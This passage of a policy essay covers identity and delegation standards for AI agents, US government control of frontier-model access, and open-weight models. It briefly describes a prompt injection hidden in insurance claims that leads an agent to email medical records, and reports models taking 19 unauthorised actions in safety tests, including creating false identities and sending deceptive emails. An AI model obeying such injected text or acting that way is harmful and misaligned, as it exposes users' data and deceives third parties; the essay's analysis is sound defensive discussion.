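4. The helper asks the operating system about the program, such as which user account runs it and where its file is, and compares the answers with the conditions.
5. If they match, the helper gives the program its certificate.

SPIRE's documentation calls these checks attestation, but they are weaker than the signed hardware report an enclave produces. They depend on the operating system, so someone who controls it could probably pass off one program as another.

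The certificate expires after a limited time, so someone who steals the private key can use it only until then. The helper can fetch a new certificate automatically.

When two programs connect, each sends its certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. This is mutual TLS, a stricter form of the encryption that protects websites, where normally only the website has to identify itself. SPIFFE also permits tokens, which are signed strings that a program sends with its request. Anyone who intercepts a token can reuse it, so SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible. Tokens are sometimes necessary because a proxy between the two programs may end the encrypted connection and start another.

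A developer can use these identities to limit which programs load a model. Suppose 500 programs run on its cluster and only the model server needs the weights. The storage service that holds the weights requires mutual TLS and permits only the model server's identifier. A researcher's script on the same cluster has a valid certificate, but it contains a different identifier, so the service refuses the script's request.

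The storage service needs the list because, if it accepted any valid certificate, all 500 programs could read the weights. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) warns against treating successful authentication as permission. The developer also has to restrict who can edit SPIRE's conditions, because an administrator could change them to give the researcher's script the model server's identity.

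### Trading one token for another

A certificate identifies the program but not the person using it. To identify the person, the standards build on OAuth, the system that lets someone connect a scheduling app to their calendar without giving the app their password. An authorization server issues the app an access token, which the app sends to the calendar service with each request.

The insurance portal cannot simply forward the employee's own token to everyone, because each recipient could then use it to do whatever she can do. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard from January 2020, define a way to trade it for a more limited one. The new token can specify four things:

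| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person on whose behalf the request is made | The employee |
| Actor | The program acting for that person | The insurer's portal |
| Audience | The service that may accept the token | The vendor's assistant |
| Scope | What the token permits | Asking questions, but not changing claims |

A token that lists several services (audiences) and several permissions (scopes) grants every permission at every service. Three permissions and four services give twelve combinations, so it is safer for the portal to request a separate token for each service.

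Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which the token names both the employee and the portal, from impersonation, in which it names only the employee. With impersonation, the receiving service cannot detect that a program is acting for her. Delegation is more useful for governance because an investigator can later see which program sent a request.

A token can also list the programs that handled the request earlier. But Jones and colleagues forbid services from basing access decisions on that list. Services may consider only the current actor and the token's main fields. Suppose a government bars requests that have passed through a particular reseller. A server two companies after the reseller might see its name in the token, but a server that follows their standard is not allowed to refuse the request for that reason. Only the company that receives the request directly from the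 reseller could refuse it on those grounds.

Cancelling a token does not automatically cancel the tokens programs have obtained in exchange for it. If the insurer dismisses the employee at noon, a token the vendor obtained at 11:59 keeps working until it expires, unless the companies have built a way to pass on the cancellation. Short lifetimes limit this problem, and the token in one of the standard's examples lasts one minute.

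### Standards for inside and between companies

Token exchange leaves many details open, and the IETF is working on several standards to specify them. According to IETF notes from a July 2026 meeting, Brian Campbell, who edited the token exchange standard, suggested using OAuth outside a trust domain and the new workload identity standards within it.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) covers requests inside one trust domain. When a request arrives from outside, a gateway exchanges its token for an internal one, which programs then pass along unchanged. The internal token names the user and the purpose, and it can include details that no program may alter. In the draft's example, a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares, and the token lasts six minutes. A hacked program could not change the order to 1,000 shares, because the token's signature would no longer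 match.

The same example includes the customer's country, "US", which was not in the original request. The issuing service determined the country, but the draft does not specify how. The draft also lets a program without a token from the user identify that user in an unsigned note, although the service must first authenticate the program and check that it is allowed to make the request. A valid signature therefore shows that the service issued the token, but not that the user took part.

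*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to carry a user's identity from one organisation to another. A program in the first organisation asks its own authorization server for a grant, which works like a signed letter of introduction to the other organisation's authorization server. The second server checks the signature and issues an access token for its own services. The two organisations must already have agreed to trust each other's keys.

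Either server may add, remove or change details about the user. One reason is that the same person may be "johndoe" in one organisation and "doe.john" in the other. Another is privacy. For example, a bank can tell a payment company a customer's transaction limit without revealing the type of account.

| Standard | Purpose | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Identifying programs | Published and in use |
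| Token exchange | Trading one token for another | IETF standard since 2020 |
| Identity chaining | Carrying a user's identity between organisations | Approved and waiting for publication |
| Transaction tokens | Carrying it within one organisation | Agreed by the working group, which planned to submit it for approval in December |
| WIMSE architecture | An overall design for workload identity across systems | Draft, with the part on crossing organisations unfinished |

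Companies can use identity chaining before its specification is published. The IETF reports many implementations, including one in version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source login server.

### One employee, four organisations

Suppose that, as in June, a model is closed to anyone whom export law counts as a foreign person. The insurance employee is an Indian citizen with a green card, so she may use it. Her employer saw the card when it hired her, and its authorization server records "US person: yes". If every organisation supports identity chaining, her question could travel with these simplified tokens:

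| Step | Signed by | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors | Audience | Scope | US person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Insurer | Employee 4417 | None | None | Portal | Read claims, use assistant | Yes |
| Insurer to vendor | Insurer | User 83c1 | Portal | None | Vendor | Use assistant | Yes |
| Vendor to reseller | Vendor | User 83c1 | Assistant | Portal | Reseller | Query model | Yes |
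| Reseller to model | Reseller | User 83c1 | Reseller's gateway | Assistant, portal | Model server | Query model | Yes |

Before anything leaves the company, the insurer replaces her employee number with a pseudonym and removes the permission to read claims. Each later organisation checks the previous one's signature and then signs its own token. The model server checks that the last token comes from the reseller, has not expired, is addressed to the server and contains a "yes".

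Suppose the vendor ignores the insurer's token and calls the reseller with its own API key. The reseller knows only that the vendor is calling, so the last token names the vendor as its subject and has no "US person" entry. If the model server refuses such requests, it shuts out the employee and all the vendor's other American users. If it treats the vendor, an American company, as the user, it also admits the vendor's customers in Toronto. Anthropic faced a similar choice in June.

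It would be worse if the vendor filled in the missing value. A programmer who keeps getting errors about the field might set it to "yes" for everyone. The resulting token would have a valid signature and look exactly like an accurate one.

A company can also lose the information while following good security practice. Salowey and colleagues suggest that a gateway at the edge of an organisation replace detailed program identities with general ones, because internal names can help attackers. Such a gateway could easily discard the "US person" field too, unless someone has configured it to keep that field.

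Even if everyone behaves properly, the model server can check only the reseller's signature. Its operator has to trust that the reseller copied the field correctly from the vendor's token, that the vendor copied it correctly from the insurer's, and that the insurer looked at the right document. The operator also has to trust that the employee typed the question herself and that the answer goes only to her. If the vendor stores answers to save money, it might show hers to a user in Toronto who asks the same question the next day, and no token would reveal this.

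### Agents that work overnight

AI agents make this harder because they keep working when their user is away. Suppose that at 5 pm the employee asks an agent to review 2,000 claims, then goes home. If the agent works for eight hours and each token lasts six minutes, it needs 80 tokens, and she is not there to approve any of them.

The insurer could give the agent a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential for obtaining new access tokens. Jones and colleagues allow this when a program must work while the user is away, but a thief might be able to use a stolen refresh token all night. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise against issuing refresh tokens across organisations, because the agent could continue after the user had logged out or lost access.

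Salowey and colleagues propose that a program doing delayed work obtain fresh credentials with narrower permissions. The credentials should name the program as the actor and be tied to its own identity, which makes them harder for a thief to use. This seems better because the insurer can check at each renewal that the employee still works there and has not cancelled the task. But the agent stops if the insurer's authorization server fails at 2 am.

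The agent may also create other agents, such as one to read medical reports and another to check repair bills. Each should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Salowey and colleagues want these limits set again at every handover. Otherwise, a chain of agents could end up with far more authority than the employee gave the first one. They also require systems to distinguish what an agent does for a particular person from what it does on its own initiative.

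The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, came to similar conclusions in its 2025 paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. It wanted agents to act under their own identities with explicitly delegated authority, instead of posing as the user. It thought existing standards could handle simple agents within one organisation, but not those that work across several organisations or delegate tasks to others. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to AI agents.

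Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, take the same approach. The authors, who include employees of OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division, reuse OAuth and the workload identity standards instead of inventing new ones. Other proposals address specific gaps:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that the existing standards have no consistent way to describe who is acting for whom across different kinds of token, or to classify the actor.
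- Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, would have each transaction token name both the agent and the person or organisation behind it.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out six ways to record the chain of actors, which differ in how much of it they disclose. Some of them would let a recipient verify the chain.

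There may be too many proposals for handling agents and delegation. According to IETF (2026) meeting minutes from June, George Fletcher, a co-author of the transaction token draft, used Claude to search for recent drafts on the subject and found 32 from the previous six months, a number he called overwhelming. The IETF's charter text for its OAuth group lists agents that act across several organisations as work still to do. Until the group settles on an approach, two companies could each follow a published draft and still be unable to read each other's tokens.

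No version of these tokens can show that an agent is doing what its user wants. If one of the 2,000 claims contains hidden text telling the agent to email medical records to a stranger, and the agent obeys, its token is still genuine and still names the employee. The insurer can limit the harm by not giving the agent permission to send email. A transaction token can also prevent changes to the number of shares in an order, but an instruction such as "review these claims" is too vague to protect in the same way.

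### Who would vouch for nationality or ownership?

The tokens can carry the claim "US person: yes" through four organisations, but none of the standards establishes that the claim is true. SPIFFE gives the example of two companies that share a customer. One company receives a request for the customer's data, with a signed statement from the other that the customer has logged in. SPIFFE calls it a bad idea to trust the statement blindly, because a hacker or a dishonest employee at the other company could claim to have authenticated anyone.

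SPIFFE also advises an authority to make statements only about people and programs under its own control. The last token in the insurance example goes against this advice because the reseller signs a statement about the immigration status of someone it has never dealt with.

The organisations would also have to agree on what the statement means. American tax law can count a foreign engineer as a "US person" if they have spent enough time in the country on a work visa, but export law treats the same engineer as a foreign person. If the insurer took the field from its payroll system, it could send a "yes" that was correct for tax purposes but wrong for deciding access to the model.

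Employers are the obvious candidates to vouch for a user's nationality. In the United States, new employees must state on a government form whether they are citizens, permanent residents or otherwise allowed to work. But that last group includes both refugees, whom the June order did not restrict, and people on work visas, whom it did, so an employer would need to ask further questions to tell them apart. People who use a model privately have no employer to do this, so they would need a government credential or an ID check like those OpenAI uses.

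Ownership is more difficult because it can change overnight. A SPIFFE identifier doesn't establish who owns a company, since anyone can choose a trust domain's name and no authority connects that name to a legal entity. A data centre's certificate can be valid without revealing that its tenant has a parent company in Shanghai. A bank that has already checked a company's owners could sign a statement about them, but it would take on legal risk for little reward. The statement would also need to expire quickly, because a credential that lasts a year could stay valid for months after the company is sold.

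Incentives matter as much as records. If an insurer truthfully reports "no", its employee is blocked, and a vendor that passes the answer on may lose a customer. A government that wanted to rely on such tokens would have to decide whose statements count, which documents they must check and who pays if a statement is false. Without those rules, a developer would have as much reason to switch the model off for everyone as Anthropic had in June.

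### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

A government agency could vouch for people directly, using a credential that lets the holder reveal one fact at a time. Two formats for this are SD-JWT, a type of signed token, and mdoc, an international standard for documents such as mobile driving licences. An SD-JWT credential could work as follows:

1. The agency takes each fact about the employee, such as her name, date of birth and "US person: yes", and adds a long random number to it. It hashes each combination and signs the list of hashes.
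2. The employee keeps the signed list, the facts and the random numbers on her phone.
3. When a model requires proof, her phone sends the signed list, the single fact "US person: yes" and the random number that belongs to it.
4. The model server hashes the fact and the number together, finds the result in the list and checks the agency's signature.

The server learns nothing about the other facts. Without the random numbers, it could work out the user's nationality, for example, by hashing all of the roughly 200 nationalities and checking which result was in the list.

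This would fix the main weakness in the insurance example. The vendor and the reseller could pass along the agency's signed list but not alter it, so the model server would no longer depend on them to copy the answer correctly. If the employee's phone also had to sign a new challenge each time, as a chip does in a location check, no one could reuse an intercepted proof.

But the vendor could still attach her proof to someone else's question. Her phone could sign the question too, but this would help only partly, because the vendor adds its own instructions before sending the text to the model. The server could check that the text contains her signed question, but not that she agreed to the rest. Delegation becomes a problem again if an agent works for her overnight, because she is not there to approve each proof.

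Credentials can also go out of date. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists a draft called Token Status List, which defines a way to publish whether credentials in these and other formats are still valid. A status list can show that the agency has cancelled a credential, but only if someone has told the agency that the facts have changed.

Hiding the employee's name does not make her anonymous, because the signed list is the same each time she uses it. Two companies could compare their records and find that they have the same user. To prevent this, the agency could give her a batch of credentials and have her use each one once. A stronger method is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that would prove she holds a valid credential with a "yes" in it without showing the server the credential.

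If users were completely anonymous, a developer could not recognise someone it had already banned. The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude used about 24,000 accounts, and with unlinkable proofs one eligible person could have opened them all. A reasonable compromise is to give each user a pseudonym that stays the same at one developer but differs between developers. A developer could then ban a user without knowing who they were, provided that the agency gave each person only one such identity.

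## The White House list of trusted partners

A credential can prove that a user meets a condition, but someone has to set that condition. OpenAI and Anthropic set the conditions for their own newest models until the summer of 2026, when the US government began to influence which organisations received a model first.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models before release. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and in May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements covered testing but not the choice of customers. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often removed safeguards so that testers could look for national security risks.

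The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview led officials to go further. The leading laboratories cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft executive order would have required a 90-day review before release, but President Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he worried the order would weaken America's lead in AI, The Next Web reports.

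### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June Trump signed a milder version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The threshold is classified, so a developer may have to ask whether its model is above it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

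The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Some news reports incorrectly described this period as the 30 days before public release. If a developer had a covered model ready on 1 September and gave the government the full 30 days, the partners could receive it on 1 October. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so public release could follow a day or months later.

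The developer and the government choose the partners together. The stated purpose of early access is secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, but the order doesn't define "trusted partner."

| Decision | Who makes it under the order | What the order leaves open or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is covered | The NSA's director | The test and the threshold |
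| Whether the government gets early access | The developer | The detailed terms of access |
| Who the trusted partners are | The developer and the government | The criteria and the names |
| When the public gets the model | The developer | The length of the partners' head start |

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's export controls. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so an organisation left off a partner list could not use it to challenge the decision.

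Developers have reasons to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners themselves. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that those who join early may be able to shape the partner networks.

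### GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers

The government influenced a partner list before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers rather than to the public.

Accounts of the government's role differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each name. OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the release at the government's request, but wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The two processes may have been equivalent in practice if OpenAI would have removed any name that officials disliked.

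OpenAI did not think the model required this. It judged Sol better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and placed it below the company's risk threshold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. It also said such a process should not become the long-term default.

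The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, 12 days after the limited release.

### Gold Eagle

Order 14409 also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the government launched as Gold Eagle on 14 July. According to the White House (2026), it collects reports of vulnerabilities from many industries, decides which are most urgent, coordinates checks and helps organisations fix them.

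Three days later, CNBC reported that the government was also taking control of access to new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* repeats a claim by two unnamed people that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need government approval. One source said Gold Eagle would handle the approvals. According to Quartz (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

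Neither the White House's announcement nor the order gives Gold Eagle any authority over access to models. The order covers the clearinghouse and the choice of partners in separate sections. CNBC's source could still be right, because the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have a role in both, and the same officials could do both jobs.

A permanent government power to approve every partner list remains unconfirmed, but there is much better evidence that the government influenced particular lists. OpenAI confirmed the government's request about GPT-5.6, and the Commerce Department chose the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

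### The unpublished framework

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, and officials reviewed it with invited companies the next day. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already suggested changes to a draft, according to Fortune (2026), though a White House official said many more companies were involved. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the government did not intend to publish the framework.

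Some of the rulebook's contents leaked. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. Open-weight models appear to be exempt. Under the rulebook, developers should submit a nearly launch-ready version for review by officials from several agencies.

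During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. These restrictions could matter a great deal because a company can otherwise use a powerful model internally before outsiders know about it.

The leaks did not make clear who could become a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies did not know how to join.

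*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) found in October that there were still no established criteria. The framework itself was still unpublished later that month, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The administration does not appear to have published either by early December.

The administration's recent public work with the companies has concerned a different agreement, which covers how they supervise their models rather than who receives the models first. At the end of September, six of them (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers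 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee review by 31 January 2027.

### What officials know that companies don't

The best argument for government involvement is that officials have information about threats that developers lack. Intelligence agencies may know which power companies foreign hackers are targeting, or that an apparently ordinary customer works with a foreign spy service, neither of which a developer would find in a company register. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, made a related point about testing, saying that CAISI's national security expertise complements the company's own work.

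The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Officials may well have known more than Anthropic did about the South Korean Mythos partner whose links to China reportedly worried them. But the warning that led to the Fable 5 shutdown came from Amazon's researchers, not secret intelligence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, officials expressed a general concern about cybersecurity but did not publicly identify a threat OpenAI had missed.

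There is better evidence for government testing. Nolan reports that in July Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations during its tests, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had turned off some safeguards and given the models internet access, so the result does not show how the models behave in ordinary use. The tests still revealed behaviour that developers and governments needed to know about. But a government can run such tests and disclose its findings without choosing a developer's customers.

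Information about threats is also more useful for excluding a partner than for choosing one. Secret intelligence may show that a customer is dangerous, but it will seldom help anyone choose between two regional hospitals. An official who knows of a dangerous customer can warn the developer without approving the rest of the list.

### Is it a licensing system?

Critics on both left and right call the scheme licensing in disguise. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 release, argued that developers now needed permission to release their best models, and that even the administration did not seem to know what developers had to do to get it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer.

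The request clearly changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch but was releasing a limited preview because the government had asked. It is less clear that the company agreed out of fear of export controls. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic. The threat may have made refusal less attractive, but OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate.

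So far the scheme looks more like a demand for consultation, with a possible penalty for companies that resist, than a licensing system. "Licensing" also suggests that the government refuses some applications, but newer models such as Fable 5.2 have reached the public since July, and the known effect on OpenAI in June was a delay of less than two weeks.

The complaint about missing safeguards is stronger. An ordinary licensing system has published requirements, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked for much of this in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Their nine questions included which laws the government was relying on, how a company could contest a decision, and how officials would distinguish an isolated bypass of a model's filters from an unacceptable danger. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. About a week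 after that period, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still secret.

Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. An informal request largely avoids this check. OpenAI had little reason to sue over a short delay, and a customer left off the list would struggle to identify a government decision to challenge. Anthropic did not sue even over a formal order.

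Secrecy also makes abuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. Nothing in the public record suggests that anything similar has happened. But if it did, voters might never find out, because nobody has to publish the list.

### Who gains from secret criteria?

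On 9 September, 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some parts may need to stay secret, but warned that showing the rules only to the largest AI companies could entrench those companies' position.

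The evidence is mixed on whether the framework favors the largest developers. Those companies got to edit the draft, but the reported framework covers only the most advanced closed models, so its delays and security requirements fall mainly on them. Smaller laboratories told Nolan that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" models, which is plausible, but they have not shown that this is happening.

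The argument is more convincing for the organisations that want to use the models. Early access lets a company find and repair its vulnerabilities before attackers can use the same model. A large bank with lobbyists in Washington can ask officials how to qualify. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get cybersecurity help, but they are the least likely to work out how to qualify without published criteria.

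The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for partners based on what an organisation does. This would be fairly easy and would not require the government to reveal its test. For example, an attacker could not learn the NSA's threshold from a rule that partners must run essential services and meet a certain security standard. Officials could still reject an applicant on secret grounds. The federation also wants federally funded research centres to assess the test, because the NSA's director currently has authority over both the test and the decision to apply it to a model.

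### Bills in Congress

The administration could adopt these reforms itself, but a later administration could abandon them just as easily. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* therefore calls for legislation.

The FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House, would put a civilian-led body in charge of overseeing frontier models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was revising the bill in November and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits where AI systems help build their successors. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when any bill that has not passed must start again.

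Anthropic has circulated its own proposal, which Politico published on 16 October. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic had an interest in limiting a power that the government had just used against it.

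Under that standard, the government probably could not have blocked Fable 5, because Anthropic's tests suggested that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Critics of the June order would see this as an advantage of the proposal.

The word "imminent" is more of a problem in other cases. Suppose tests show that a model can help an amateur design a dangerous pathogen, but there is no evidence that anyone is trying. The possible harm is catastrophic, yet the government might be unable to call it imminent until someone had started work. A short emergency suspension followed by a court hearing would handle this better. Although it has criticized the administration, the Center for American Progress supports a similar temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

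A court standard for blocking models would also do little about informal pressure. Officials could still ask a developer to start with 20 customers, and the developer could agree. The senators address this more directly in their letter, asking which laws permit officials to seek changes to a model when a company may face export controls for refusing, and how officials record such requests.

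## Models that anyone can download

Partner lists and licences can restrict access to a model only while its developer keeps the weights private. On 27 July 2026, less than a month after Claude Fable 5 returned, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 narrowly beat Fable 5 at some programming tasks and trailed it at others. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed on 4 November. Anyone can download either model from Hugging Face, an American website that hosts AI models.

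### What Moonshot gave away

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its model. K3 divides most of its network into 896 "experts" and uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be kept in memory. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the same total number of parameters for the newer model.

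Moonshot released both models under its own licences. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that people may use, modify and redistribute K3.1 Pro for free, with two conditions. A company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) quotes an earlier Moonshot licence that added only the second condition to a standard open-source licence.

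Neither condition concerns a user's nationality or purpose. Moonshot could sue a large cloud company that broke either one, but it has no technical way to stop a copy from running.

A developer that releases a model's weights has to build any safeguards into the model itself. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, and Metro Libre reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the problems in Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version. The reduction was modest, and someone with suitable data could probably restore the missing skills with further training.

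Training a model to refuse requests is no more reliable. TechInformed reports that US and British government testers found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the model refused none of them.

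### What it takes to run a copy

Memory determines how many chips a private copy needs. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough to hold the model and the working data for users' conversations.

K3 is nearly three times as large. At 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes. Willison gives the download size as 1,560 gigabytes, probably because the storage format adds scaling values and some parts of the model use more than 4 bits. Twelve H200s could barely hold the file, and two servers with eight chips each would leave about 700 gigabytes free.

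Other estimates are higher. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that vLLM, a popular program for running models, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a setup with 64 or more chips. All of these are well below the 12 million TPP at which the US remote-access rule applies:

| Model | Chips | TPP | Share of the US threshold |
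|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters | 8 H200s | 127,000 | 1.1% |
| Kimi K3, smallest practical H200 setup | 16 H200s | 253,000 | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3, vLLM's minimum | 8 GB300s | 432,000 | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3, Mozilla's setup with GB300s | 64 GB300s | 3,456,000 | 29% |

A Chinese company could therefore rent enough H200s from one foreign data centre to run 47 copies of K3 without reaching the threshold. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, running one copy on 16 chips would cost about $58,000 a month. That is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for a small company or a successful criminal gang.

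Training K3 on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, however, would take 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations, calculated the same way. A cluster at the US threshold, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, would need almost a year to do this.

The threshold can also affect a large public service. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations for K3. A cluster at the threshold, using 8-bit numbers and again running at 40 percent of maximum speed, could produce 50 tokens a second for about 58,000 people at once. The real number would probably be much lower, because chips are less efficient when they generate text than when they train a model. A chatbot with tens of millions of users would need more computing power than such a cluster has.

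Thresholds for computing power can thus restrict training a model and serving it to many users, but not running a single private copy. Lowering the US threshold enough to cover a private copy would mean checking customers who rent just two servers. The lower threshold would still not cover chips from other countries. Huawei's Ascend chips could run K3.1 Pro on the day Moonshot released the weights, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026).

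### How far behind are open models?

Ungated copies of open-weight models would matter much less if these models were years behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. It takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a measure of general ability designed for comparisons over time, and finds the first date when a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

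On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity comes from *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's research on the subject. In October, Epoch AI compared models on an index of cyber abilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model at the time, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

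Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in July, using 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven on the long attacks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, matched GLM-5.2 to closed models from December 2025 for general ability and February 2026 for hacking.

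| Source | Ability | Open model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |

Open models usually lag further behind in hacking than in general ability, but CAISI found the opposite, so the gap is not always larger in cybersecurity. K3 does fit the usual pattern. TechInformed reports that K3 failed to take control of the program in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best comparison models succeeded in 20 on average.

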